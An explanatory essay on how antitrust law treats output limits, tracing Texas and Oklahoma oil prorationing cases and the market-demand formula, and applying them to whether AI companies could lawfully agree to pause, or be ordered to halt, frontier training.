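# Government production quotas and antitrust law: Texas oil, California raisins and a mandated halt to AI training

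## Why an output limit can be illegal for firms and lawful for a government

A production quota is a legal ceiling on how much of a product its makers may produce or sell. Several American governments ran quotas of this kind in the 1930s and 1940s. Texas limited the number of barrels that an oil well could produce in a month, and California kept part of its raisin crop off the open market. The general name for such a scheme is prorationing: a government sets a limit on total output and divides it among the producers by a formula. (California's statute has the shorter words "proration" and "prorate".)

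If Texas oil companies had agreed among themselves to make the same cuts as the state ordered, they would have risked prosecution under antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. The same oil would have stayed in the ground and buyers would have paid the same higher price, but the legality of the cuts depends largely on who made the decision.

In 2026 this old distinction became relevant to AI. Leaders of rival AI companies called for slower development of the most capable systems, and critics replied that a joint slowdown would be an illegal restriction on output. Another possibility is a mandated halt, in which binding law, rather than an agreement among the companies, stops specified AI training. Oil and raisins are useful precedents because in both industries a government made producers supply less than they could have.

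### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, reproduced in FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with other countries. All three require at least two parties, so a company that decides alone to produce less does not violate section 1.

Taken literally, the section would outlaw most business contracts, since every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts have therefore long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff or prosecutor proves the agreement existed, the court does not consider its justification or effects.

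An agreement among competitors to cut output is ordinarily illegal per se, like price fixing. The two have nearly the same economic effect. If every seller of a good produces a fifth less, buyers compete for what remains and the price rises, even if the sellers never discussed price.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out this reasoning in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had capped the number of football games that its member colleges could televise. The trial court found that many more games would have been televised without the cap, and that the cap raised the price networks paid. The Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It declined to apply the per se rule to the NCAA because sports teams cannot play each other at all unless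 they first agree on such things as the size of the field and the number of players. The Court therefore considered the association's justifications, but it still struck the plan down, noting that good motives do not save an otherwise anticompetitive practice.

The U.S. Department of Justice's primer on collusion, *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, lists several excuses that courts reject and that an oil producer around 1930 would have found very familiar. Conspirators cannot defend price fixing by arguing that the agreed prices were reasonable, that the agreement was necessary to prevent ruinous competition, or that they only wanted each to have a fair share of the market. According to the department's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), the agreement is itself the crime, even if nobody carries it out. Prosecutors can prove a mutual understanding from circumstantial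 evidence, without a signed document. However, an invitation to collude that nobody accepts is not a crime under section 1.

A corporation that violates the Act faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. In some circumstances the maximum fine can rise to twice the gain or loss. Private parties and state and local governments can sue for three times their damages, and they can use a successful federal prosecution as evidence. A separate section of the Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets government lawyers ask a court to stop the conduct. Criminal penalties were much lighter when the oil quotas began. The maximum fine was $5,000 until 1955, and the offence was a misdemeanor until 1974.

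### The rule of capture

One reason to limit oil output, apart from the price, comes from property law. Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it drained from under a neighbour's land. Fambrough, in *The Rule of Capture and Subterranean Fluids*, notes that the rule is nicknamed the "big-pump theory" because the landowner with the biggest pump ends up with the oil.

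This matters because oil and gas, unlike coal, move through the rock toward any well that lowers the pressure, and a single reservoir often lies beneath many separately owned tracts. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Ohio Oil Company v. Indiana* (1900) that no owner can draw on the common supply without leaving less for the others. The speed of extraction matters too, because natural gas or water pressure pushes the oil up. Resources' *Oil and the law of capture* describes how hurried drilling used up that pressure too early, which made much of the oil more expensive to recover or left it underground for good.

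Suppose A and B each own the land over half of an oil pool, and fast pumping by either one spoils the pressure for both. In this invented example, the pool yields a million barrels if both pump slowly and 700,000 otherwise.

| | B pumps slowly | B pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A pumps slowly** | A gets 500,000; B gets 500,000 | A gets 150,000; B gets 550,000 |
| **A pumps fast** | A gets 550,000; B gets 150,000 | A gets 350,000; B gets 350,000 |

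If B pumps slowly, A gets 500,000 barrels by also pumping slowly and 550,000 by pumping fast. If B pumps fast, A gets 150,000 barrels by pumping slowly and 350,000 by also pumping fast. So A gets more oil by pumping fast whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both pump fast and get 350,000 barrels each, instead of the 500,000 each they would have got by pumping slowly.

An owner who slows production alone loses oil without conserving any. If A slows down while B keeps pumping as fast as it can, the pool still yields only 700,000 barrels, and B gets 200,000 barrels that A would otherwise have pumped.

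Real landowners understood this. Norvell, writing in the *Arkansas Law Review*, describes how the rule of capture encourages each tract owner to drill as many wells and pump as quickly as possible to be sure of a "fair share". The law's remedy for drainage also encourages drilling. In *Coastal Oil & Gas Corp. v. Garza Energy Trust* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court threw out an award of $543,776 to landowners who said their gas had flowed to a neighbouring tract after an operator there fractured the rock. The court held that the rule of capture barred the claim, and justified the rule on the ground that an owner who fears drainage can drill a well too. It also mentioned another protection, which is that the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, may limit production to prevent drainage.

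A and B could agree to run the whole pool as one operation and share the proceeds, as owners sometimes do. This arrangement, called unitization, can increase the total amount of oil recovered, so there is a respectable argument that it helps buyers. An agreement to limit output across all of a state's fields so that the price recovers has no such argument and looks like exactly what section 1 forbids. Even a deal confined to one pool is fragile when there are many owners, because any owner who stays out can drain oil from beneath the land of those who signed.

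### The powers of the states and of Congress

In the United States, the states and Congress get their power to intervene in different ways. The states have a general power to govern, traditionally called the police power, so a state legislature does not need a specific grant in the federal Constitution for each law. This power covers street crime, schools, zoning and much else, including oil wells. In *Ohio Oil*, an oil company argued that an Indiana statute against waste amounted to taking its property. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, and called the law a regulation of a subject that "especially comes within [the state's] lawful authority".

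Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The important one for quotas comes from the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States, and with the Indian Tribes" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce*, 2021). The Sherman Act rests on the same power.

Courts have also read the clause to bar state laws that unduly restrict interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is known as the dormant commerce clause. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) calls it a "negative command" that the clause contains alongside the grant of power to Congress. How strict the command is remains unsettled. In *Ross*, the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including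 pigs raised in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reads the decision as a general narrowing of the doctrine.

A state quota on a product with a national market can be challenged under the dormant commerce clause and the Sherman Act. But in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about California raisins, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state imposes as sovereign.

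### The same problem in AI training

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Few companies do this, and they compete hard.

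On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, paying subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

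In June, before the lawsuit, Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause takes the form of rivals promising one another to hold back new products, and that a court which saw it as an output restriction would find it illegal per se. Felstead also explains that companies would want an agreement because a developer that pauses alone accomplishes little while the others carry on. Anthropic's view is that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months, but no company paused.

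A cautious AI developer is in a similar position to the two landowners, except that one company's training run does not drain a fixed pool that belongs partly to its rivals. If the developer stops training, it falls behind those rivals, and the danger it hoped to reduce remains as long as somebody else keeps going.

The closest precedent in Felstead's account weighs against using safety to justify an agreed pause. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that only a failed safety test could trigger, because the risks from frontier AI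 are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not parties to any transaction. This reading seems fair, but a company's lawyers couldn't rely on it. The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. Even if no prosecutor brings a case, a company can face years of class actions and claims for triple damages.

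### Agreement, encouragement and command

Two Texas oil fields show the different ways in which an industry can come to produce less.

In 1927 the new Yates Field was producing more than 192,000 barrels a day with no pipeline to carry them away. William Farish, the president of Humble Oil, proposed that the operators voluntarily limit production. In return, Humble would build a pipeline and take 30,000 barrels a day. Without official involvement, this would have been simply an agreement among firms to limit output. Each operator could lawfully have cut its own output for its own reasons, but promising one another to do so created the legal risk. The subscribers who sued the AI companies make the same distinction. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they do not object to each company deciding individually to slow down.

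Farish did have some official encouragement. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*, the Texas attorney general had informally promised to look the other way, but this guaranteed nothing about the future. The promise also did not oblige anyone to take part. Gulf and Pure, both large companies, stayed out, and overproduction at Yates continued. Under this kind of encouragement, the firms are still the ones making the agreement. Amodei suggested something similar in his essay, that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The value of a waiver depends on who grants it and with what authority. For instance, a federal official's decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general.

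Then in 1928 the Railroad Commission limited production at another West Texas field, Hendrick, where careless drilling had flooded more than half the wells within a year of the field's discovery. The commission set the limit at 150,000 barrels a day, a fifth of what the field could produce, and divided that amount among the operators by a formula. The approach came from Farish's voluntary scheme. Within a year the price of oil had risen and steadied, as a cartel would have hoped. But this time a state agency had ordered the limit under a 1919 statute, so operators who complied were obeying the law rather than an agreement with their competitors.

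A mandated halt to AI training would be a command in this sense. Felstead argues that if a statute required frontier developers to stop at a specified threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a binding legal mandate is not a conspiracy. The government would then need both the power to issue the command and a lawful reason for doing so.

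## Preventing waste or supporting the price: the legal grounds for limiting oil output

Texas justified its first oil quotas as a way to prevent waste, and the legal dispute over them was largely about what counted as waste. Physical waste is oil or gas permanently lost through careless production, for example by exhausting a field's pressure too fast, so a limit that prevents it saves oil. Economic waste is the loss attributed to producing more than the market will take at a profitable price. A limit aimed at preventing it supports the price, as a cartel would. In 1929 Texas law expressly excluded economic waste as a reason for a quota, but by the end of 1932 it let the state match output to market demand.

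### The first Texas orders

The Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1866-1939* records that the commission endorsed the voluntary Yates scheme of 1927. When the commission issued its first binding order, for Hendrick in April 1928, it could easily point to the flooded wells there as physical waste.

In March 1929 the Texas legislature amended the state's conservation law to say that waste "shall not be construed to mean economic waste". The amended law listed the kinds of loss it covered, such as gas escaping into the air and water flooding an oil-bearing layer. That October the Railroad Commission nevertheless based an order for the Panhandle field on market demand. In August 1930 it did the same for the whole state, limiting output to 750,000 barrels a day, about 50,000 fewer than the year before.

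The commission's defenders argued that matching output to demand also prevented physical waste, because oil that nobody would buy had to go into storage, where some of it leaked or evaporated. The courts spent the next two years deciding whether to accept this argument.

### The East Texas field

In October 1930, weeks after the statewide order took effect, a prospector named "Dad" Joiner struck oil in Rusk County. The East Texas field was 43 miles long and five miles wide, the largest found up to that time. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, earlier quotas had depended on the cooperation of a few big companies, but East Texas had thousands of small producers. When the Railroad Commission tried to limit the field to 90,000 barrels a day in April 1931, opponents got a court injunction that blocked enforcement.

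By mid-August the field was producing 738,000 barrels a day on official figures, nearly three-tenths of national output, and unofficial reports put production on the last day before the state intervened at about a million barrels. These figures come from *Legal Planning of Petroleum Production*, a 1933 study by Marshall and Meyers, two lawyers who favoured planned production. The average posted price of a common grade of crude was 18 cents a barrel at the end of July. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, some East Texas oil sold for as little as two cents a barrel, although it cost about 80 cents a barrel to produce.

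Operators kept up production when oil prices were low. A well cost $20,000 to $30,000 to drill, and a small operator had usually borrowed much of the money. With interest to pay and neighbours draining the same reservoir, an operator who got less for each barrel had a reason to pump more.

### MacMillan confines the commission to physical waste

Alfred MacMillan's East Texas wells could produce 50,000 barrels a day, but the Railroad Commission of Texas ordered him to cut output to 1,455. On July 28, 1931, three federal judges held in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* that the order was void as to him.

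The commission had only the powers that the legislature had given it, and the legislature had excluded economic waste from them. The judges found that the orders dealt directly with economic waste and nothing else, so they had come from "usurped powers". The judges therefore did not decide whether the Constitution would let the legislature itself limit oil output to market demand.

There was strong evidence that the commission was trying to support the price of oil. It had set the field's allowable (the amount of oil that a well, field or state may produce in a given period) "without test or experimentation" to find out how fast the wells could safely flow. In May its chief supervisor had written to oil buyers, urging them to refuse oil produced above the quota and to pay as close to the posted price as possible for the rest. Refusing the excess oil could have served conservation, but the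 request about price is much harder to explain that way.

The judges accepted that slower production might keep water out of a field longer and so raise the total recovered, but they said that without careful tests in each field this was "largely theory and speculation". They also pointed out that a complete shutdown would have had the same relation to physical waste as the order did. This seems to be the best argument in the opinion. Almost any cut in output prevents some waste, so preventing some waste cannot justify the size of a cut.

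Texas punished private agreements to raise prices under its antitrust law, so the judges would not assume that the legislature had implicitly allowed a commission to raise them in cooperation with the industry.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. MacMillan* (1932) and ordered the suit dismissed. Marshall and Meyers explain that it did so because the statute had since changed, making the dispute moot. The reversal therefore did not endorse the commission's reading of the old law.

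### The 1931 statute and the troops

The Texas legislature was already in special session when the *MacMillan* ruling came. When asked whether low prices were the reason for the session, Governor Ross Sterling, a former president of Humble Oil, agreed, saying "you would not be here if oil was selling at $1.00".

Many Texans distrusted any measure that might favour big companies or raise the price of gasoline, and the act passed in August 1931 reflected this. It expressly allowed the commission to prevent physical waste by reducing output and dividing the reduction among wells, but forbade it to limit production to market demand, directly or indirectly.

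Before the commission could issue new orders, Sterling declared a state of insurrection and sent about 1,100 National Guard soldiers to shut down every well in East Texas. Their commander, Jacob Wolters, also worked for the Texas Company (Texaco) and had warned the special session that overproduction would ruin thousands of wells. The field reopened after 19 days, and about 1,800 wells were each allowed to produce up to 225 barrels a day, or roughly 400,000 for the whole field, according to TIME's *East Texas Prorated*. The posted price reached 62 cents while the wells were still shut and 77 cents by early November.

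### Champlin upholds limits tied to demand

Oklahoma's 1915 statute, by contrast, defined waste to include economic waste and production above "reasonable market demands". A producer challenging the limits there could not argue that the regulators had ignored the legislature, and had to rely mainly on the federal Constitution.

The Champlin Refining Company was almost ideally placed to challenge Oklahoma's limits on oil output. *Champlin Refining Company v. Corporation Commission of the State of Oklahoma* (Caster, 1975) describes how the company piped oil from its Oklahoma City wells to its own refinery and wasted none of it on the surface. The state still limited the wells to six per cent of what they could produce. If Champlin could use every barrel, it was unclear what waste the limit prevented.

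In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1931), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma accepted petroleum engineering evidence that a well running at full flow uses too much gas for each barrel it lifts. The well then loses pressure early, and the remaining oil has to be raised artificially, which is especially expensive in deep wells like those at Oklahoma City. A slower flow that uses less gas per barrel keeps the pressure up for longer and recovers more oil in total. The court also found that surplus oil in Oklahoma had gone into earthen reservoirs, where much of it seeped away or evaporated.

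In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission of Oklahoma* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld Oklahoma's limits on oil production. Champlin shared its pool with other owners. Full production from its wells would use up gas pressure that the others needed, and they would have to speed up their own production in self-defence. Those without a refinery or a buyer would then waste oil on the surface, however carefully Champlin handled its own. The Court also held that limits on production, as distinct from sales or transport, were consistent with the Commerce Clause.

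The Court was less convincing about price. Justice Butler wrote that none of the orders was meant to fix the price of oil or had done so, and noted that the price had fallen from more than two dollars a barrel to 35 cents while the state was limiting output. But the price might have fallen further without the limits, so the drop doesn't show that they had no effect. The two judges in the lower court's majority had been more candid. They accepted that the limits might indirectly hold the price up, but said this did not invalidate them because it was not their main purpose. The third judge concluded that the statute was part of a scheme to fix prices.

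Another section of the Oklahoma statute banned production whenever oil sold for less than its "actual value". The Court declined to rule on that section because the orders did not depend on it. The ban remains in the Oklahoma Statutes, under *Production and sale regulated* (2025).

Champlin won on only one provision of the statute, which let a court place a violator's wells under a receiver, an outside manager. The Supreme Court treated this as a punishment and struck it down because the rules were too vague for an operator to know what would trigger it.

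### Constantin's lawsuits and the Market Demand Act

*Champlin* showed that a state could limit oil output to market demand, but Texas's statute still forbade it. Constantin, an East Texas producer, had been using that ban to challenge the commission's limits since October 1931. The commission's limit was 165 barrels a day, but he said each of his wells could produce at least 5,000 without physical waste. A federal judge temporarily barred the commission from holding him below 5,000.

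Governor Sterling responded by having the troops enforce the limit instead, and he cut it to 150 barrels, then 125, then 100. In *Sterling v. Constantin*, decided in December 1932, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. It accepted that a governor has wide discretion over when to call out soldiers, but held that judges decide whether the soldiers' orders go too far. The evidence showed no military necessity for restricting Constantin's wells, and the local courts had been open throughout. The Court said that if the troops had a proper use in East Texas, it was to help the federal court carry out its orders.

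In March 1932 a Texas appeals court upheld the 1929 Panhandle order in *Danciger Oil and Refining Co. v. Railroad Commission*, reasoning that the commission could consider economic conditions if they were reasonably related to physical waste. But in October a federal court again blocked the commission's East Texas orders, finding that their settled purpose was to keep supply within market demand, which the 1931 statute prohibited.

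By then opinion in the field had changed, and in June 90 per cent of East Texas operators had asked for the return of quotas, the Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports. The state was getting more than half its income from petroleum taxes. On November 12, 1932, the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which redefined waste to include production "in excess of transportation or market facilities or reasonable market demand". The Railroad Commission could now openly limit output to match demand, which federal judges had twice found it doing without authority.

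Constantin won every one of his suits. His allowable at the end was a quarter of what it had been when he first sued.

### How far the engineering can justify a monthly limit

The need to preserve reservoir pressure supports a ceiling on how fast each field produces, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should move every month with demand, because changes in demand don't alter the rock, gas and water underground.

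Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field can produce up to 400,000 barrels a day without harming recovery, but that buyers want only 300,000 in January. Cutting output to 300,000 would not improve recovery, but it would avoid putting 100,000 barrels a day into storage. If that oil would have gone into open pits that lose a tenth of it, the cut saves 10,000 barrels a day. If it would have gone into good tanks that lose a hundredth, the cut saves 1,000. In both cases, the cut keeps 100,000 barrels a day off the market. The case for a monthly limit as a way to prevent waste therefore depends heavily on how bad the storage is, and a state could instead require better tanks.

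A fairness argument also supports matching output to demand. When a field produces more than buyers want, owners with pipelines and refineries keep selling while their neighbours' oil drains toward them. The Oklahoma district court relied partly on this argument. Texas had another remedy, a 1930 law requiring pipeline-connected buyers to purchase from producers without discrimination, but the Railroad Commission of Texas acknowledges that there was little or no effort to enforce it.

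Price can affect physical waste too. When oil is very cheap, owners abandon old wells that still contain recoverable oil, and some of it may never come up. But preventing this waste could justify raising the price without limit, since a higher price would always keep a few more wells open.

### Was conservation a pretext?

Much of the evidence that Texas limited oil output to support the price comes from supporters of the quotas. At a Texas Railroad Commission hearing in March 1931, a lawyer asked Robert Penn, whose committee represented the oil states, why the committee had not discussed price. Penn replied, "Because our attorneys told us we could be concerned only with conservation." In January 1933 the commission boasted that its orders had saved Texas operators and royalty owners more than $2 billion.

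The commission's orders also suggest that it was trying to support the price. In December 1932 it shut the whole East Texas field for two weeks, officially to measure the pressure at the bottom of the wells. The shutdown came within hours of a 25 per cent cut in crude prices and kept five million barrels off the market. Marshall and Meyers, who report this, doubted that measuring certain key wells required closing every well. They also found that the quotas barely changed after the Market Demand Act allowed the commission to consider demand. If the earlier quotas had depended on reservoir damage alone, the Act should have made more difference.

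But the damage was real. Water had ruined wells at Hendrick, surplus oil had soaked into the ground in Oklahoma, and by 1931 East Texas had, by some estimates, already lost a significant part of its natural pressure. Geologists disagreed about how much more oil slower production would save there. Marshall and Meyers thought it futile to ask whether price or conservation was the primary purpose of the limits, since effective conservation always affects the price.

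Limiting oil output both prevents waste and supports the price, but the size and timing of a limit can still show which one a regulator is pursuing. In Texas, engineering justified some limit on output, but the size of the limit and its monthly changes followed the market. After November 1932, tying the limit to the market was no longer a legal problem under the state's own statute.

### The courts defer to the commission

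Later disputes often concerned how the commission divided the total among wells. An East Texas order of the late 1930s limited most wells to 2.32 per cent of their hourly potential, but let marginal wells, which their owners might otherwise have abandoned early, produce up to 20 barrels a day. The oil company Rowan & Nichols complained that the order favoured small wells at the expense of more productive ones, and lower federal courts blocked it.

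The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co.* (1940). The company then challenged a replacement order, and in 1941 the Court ruled for the commission again. It held that the new order was consistent with the Fourteenth Amendment and that any breach of Texas law was not clear enough for a federal injunction. It said judges should not substitute their own view of a technical question for that of an expert agency. The opinion also cited *Champlin* and called the limits on the field's total output "incontestably valid," treating the lawfulness of such limits as settled. But nine years earlier, *Champlin* had upheld particular Oklahoma orders on the evidence at trial and had said that changed conditions could make a valid order unjust.

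The Court did not always defer to state regulators. In 1937 it had upheld an injunction against a Texas order that limited gas production from pipeline companies' own wells to less than their contracts required. The order's purpose was to make the companies buy gas from other owners, even though they were producing their own without waste.

### What the oil rulings imply for a training halt

*MacMillan* would be a serious obstacle for an agency that tried to stop AI training under a statute written for some other purpose. Good reasons for a halt would not give the agency the authority it lacked. A governor could not rely on declaring an emergency either, because under *Sterling* judges can decide whether the emergency justified the particular order.

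A statute that openly authorised a halt would be in a much stronger position. Frontier developers with models already on sale might benefit from the halt, and a challenger could argue that protecting them was its real purpose. But under *Champlin*, a side effect on prices did not invalidate a limit that had an independent justification. Letters from officials to the industry about maintaining prices could still support the challenger's argument.

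Limits on AI training would need a different justification from limits on oil output, because a training run does not drain a shared pool. A government would have to rely on danger to the public, which is a common reason for regulation but is harder to measure than falling pressure in a well. A compute ceiling chosen without any testing would be open to the criticism that the *MacMillan* judges made of the East Texas allowable. *Rowan & Nichols* suggests that courts would be more tolerant if an agency held hearings and explained its choice, but those cases concerned a state commission and do not settle how far a court today would defer to a federal one.

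A law that punished "unsafe training" without defining it would face the vagueness objection that defeated Oklahoma's receivership provision. A ceiling stated in FLOP would give developers a number they could check before starting a training run.

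## How Texas calculated and divided the monthly oil quota

After November 1932 the Railroad Commission could lawfully limit oil output to market demand. The Market Demand Act called for hearings to determine reasonable demand (Texas Business Review, 1962) but left most of the calculation to the commission. By the 1950s the commission had a settled monthly routine. It estimated buyers' demand for Texas crude, subtracted the output of wells exempt from the cuts, and let every other well produce the same percentage of a scheduled maximum.

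### Estimating demand

Each month the U.S. Bureau of Mines forecast how much crude oil refiners would need from each producing state. The forecast gave the commission a figure from outside the industry, though Texas was free to depart from it.

A court brief on the website Lone Dissent shows how federal officials used expected gasoline demand to estimate how much crude Texas refineries would need in December 1933. Officials expected Texas to need 1,925,000 barrels of gasoline for its own use and 5,702,000 for shipment elsewhere, or 7,627,000 in all. Natural gasoline, a light liquid that comes from natural gas, would supply 431,000 barrels, so refineries would have to make the other 7,196,000 from crude. At 44 barrels of gasoline from every 100 barrels of crude, they would need about 16.4 million barrels of crude that month, or 528,000 a day. This figure did not include Texas crude going to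 refineries in other states.

The commission also collected "nominations", in which buyers stated how much crude they planned to buy. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Annual Report of the Oil and Gas Division* (1942) lists them by district. Nominations were not contracts, and a company that both produced and bought oil had its own interest in the total. If rival refiners had exchanged these plans privately, a prosecutor might have used the exchange as evidence of an agreement to limit output.

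The three commissioners then met to set the state total. According to the Texas Observer (2008), they cut production when oil inventories were rising and let it increase when inventories were falling. This helped them correct a bad forecast, because oil left unsold one month was still in inventory the next.

The law firm Sidley Austin (2020) explains that in 1941 a Texas appeals court defined reasonable market demand as the oil needed for current consumption plus a reasonable amount for storage and working stocks. The definition leaves out price, although refiners want more oil when it is cheap. A forecast of next month's demand naturally assumes a price close to the current one, so limiting output to the forecast tended to keep the price where it was.

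### Sharing the total among fields

In the case Continental Oil brought, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1941) noted that the state's fields could produce far more oil without waste than buyers would take. The fields also competed with one another, since a refiner who could get similar oil from one pool needed less from another. The court held that all fields and operators had to share the cuts fairly, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*.

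Producers in the McElroy field of West Texas challenged the commission's orders for March to June 1941. According to an appeals court opinion by Blair (1942), those orders limited the state's output to market demand, divided it among the fields and added days when wells had to shut down. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1944 that each field should get a fair share of the state's demand, and that the commission should not calculate a separate market demand for each one. A single statewide percentage was a simple way to share the cuts, but any unfairness in the maximums it was applied to carried over into the quotas.

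### The scheduled maximum

In principle, a well's maximum could come from engineering. A field's maximum efficient rate is the fastest it can produce without reducing the amount of oil that operators eventually recover. The rate depends on what pushes the oil to the wells. Texas Business Review describes three kinds of pressure:

- In some reservoirs, gas dissolved in the oil expands and drives it toward the well. This is the least efficient kind. If too much gas escapes, it flows out of the well by itself and leaves oil behind, so the speed of production matters a great deal.
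- In others, a layer of gas above the oil pushes down on it. Operators can often keep up the pressure by forcing gas back into the layer.
- In fields such as East Texas, water pushes the oil from below. Operators can inject more water if the natural supply is too slow.

The best production rate for a whole field can be a poor one for a particular well. In a case about a limit of 34 barrels a day, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1942) heard evidence that certain wells would need wasteful production methods at that rate. It also heard evidence that faster production would let water into the field too early and reduce the total amount of oil recovered. The court allowed the commission to give the field as a whole priority over those wells.

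Finding a maximum efficient rate takes tests in each field. As a general rule the commission instead used a table, which it called a yardstick, based on a well's depth and the acreage assigned to it. It adopted one yardstick in 1947 and another for fields discovered from 1965 onward. These are some of the 1965 figures, in barrels a day, from the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Section C* (2021), a manual for operators:

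| Depth in feet | 20 acres | 40 acres | 160 acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | 39 | 74 | 238 |
| 5,000–6,000 | 52 | 102 | 310 |
| 10,000–10,500 | 96 | 192 | 515 |
| 14,000–14,500 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |

World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*, a commentary by someone who planned an oil company's supplies in the 1960s, explains that depth was a proxy for the operator's costs. The owner of a deep well had spent more on drilling and so was allowed to sell more oil. Because depth alone doesn't determine how fast a reservoir can safely produce, the yardstick was partly a way to share income, even before the commission considered demand.

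The table also gave owners some reason to drill fewer wells. At 5,000 to 6,000 feet, one well on 160 acres was allowed up to 310 barrels a day, while four wells on 40 acres each were allowed up to 408 combined, only 98 more.

Many fields had their own rules for dividing output among wells. In the Hawkins field, from 1944, the commission divided half of the total equally among the wells and half according to acreage. If ten wells on 200 acres shared 1,000 barrels a day under this formula, each well would get 50 barrels plus 2.5 for each of its acres. A well on two acres would get 55 barrels and a well on 40 acres would get 150, which is less than three times as much oil for twenty times as much land.

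A Texas appeals court upheld the Hawkins formula in 1946, but in 1961 the state's supreme court struck down an order for the Normanna gas field that divided a third of the output equally among wells and two-thirds by acreage. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*, the order had let the owner of a 0.3-acre tract produce far more gas per acre than the owner of an adjoining 230 acres. The commission's replacement order used acreage alone, with possible exceptions for small tracts.

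### Wells exempt from the cuts

The statewide percentage did not apply to every well. Marginal wells, which produced so little that owners might otherwise abandon them early, were a large exempt group. Texas law treats holding such a well's output below a minimum as waste in itself, and a 1941 statute barred the commission from doing so. But in 1943 the Texas Supreme Court let the commission restrict how much water a marginal well brought up, even though this could also reduce its oil output.

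Newly discovered fields were exempt for a different reason, to encourage exploration. In 1966 the commission lengthened the exemption for onshore fields from 18 months to 24. It also let the exemption continue until a field had eleven wells, up from six.

The exemption made a large difference to how much a well could produce. Under the current schedule, an onshore well between 5,000 and 6,000 feet deep in a newly discovered field may produce up to 160 barrels a day. A well of the same depth on 40 acres in an older field has a maximum of 102. If the commission allowed 28 per cent of that maximum, the older field's well could produce only 29 barrels a day, less than a fifth of the new well's limit.

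### The market-demand factor

The market-demand factor is the percentage of its scheduled maximum that a non-exempt well could produce in a month. Call the factor F. Let D be the estimated demand for Texas crude, E the output of exempt wells, and B the sum of the scheduled maximums of all the other wells. Exempt wells produce E and the others produce F × B. For the total to equal demand, E + F × B must equal D, so:

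**F = (D − E) / B**

For example, if D is 2.6 million barrels a day, E is 1.0 million and B is 5.7 million, non-exempt wells share 1.6 million barrels a day, and F is 1.6 / 5.7, or about 28 per cent. A well with a scheduled maximum of 100 barrels a day may then produce 28 barrels a day.

If exempt output grows from 1.0 million to 1.4 million barrels while demand stays the same, only 1.2 million barrels remain for the other wells, and F falls to 21 per cent. The 100-barrel well loses a quarter of its output.

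New wells lower the factor even when they are not exempt. If drilling raises B from 5.7 million to 6.4 million, and D and E stay the same, F falls to 25 per cent. A drop in demand also reduces the output of non-exempt wells by a larger percentage than the state's total, because exempt wells do not have to cut. If D falls by 10 per cent in the original example, non-exempt wells have to cut their output by 16 per cent.

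The formula assumes that every non-exempt well can produce its share. World Oil's commentator recalls that some could not, and that regulators had to predict the shortfall when they set the percentage. The commission would therefore have needed a factor somewhat above 28 per cent to get 1.6 million barrels.

### From 171 producing days to 100 per cent

For years the commission expressed the limit as a number of producing days. A well allowed to run for eight days in a 31-day month could produce about 26 per cent of its maximum.

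Limits mattered less during the Second World War and the boom that followed, but the Railroad Commission still issued shut-down orders in 1942, and Texas production fell by 4 per cent that year because there was not enough transport to move the oil. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* therefore oversimplifies slightly when it describes the state's wells as running at maximum capacity during the war.

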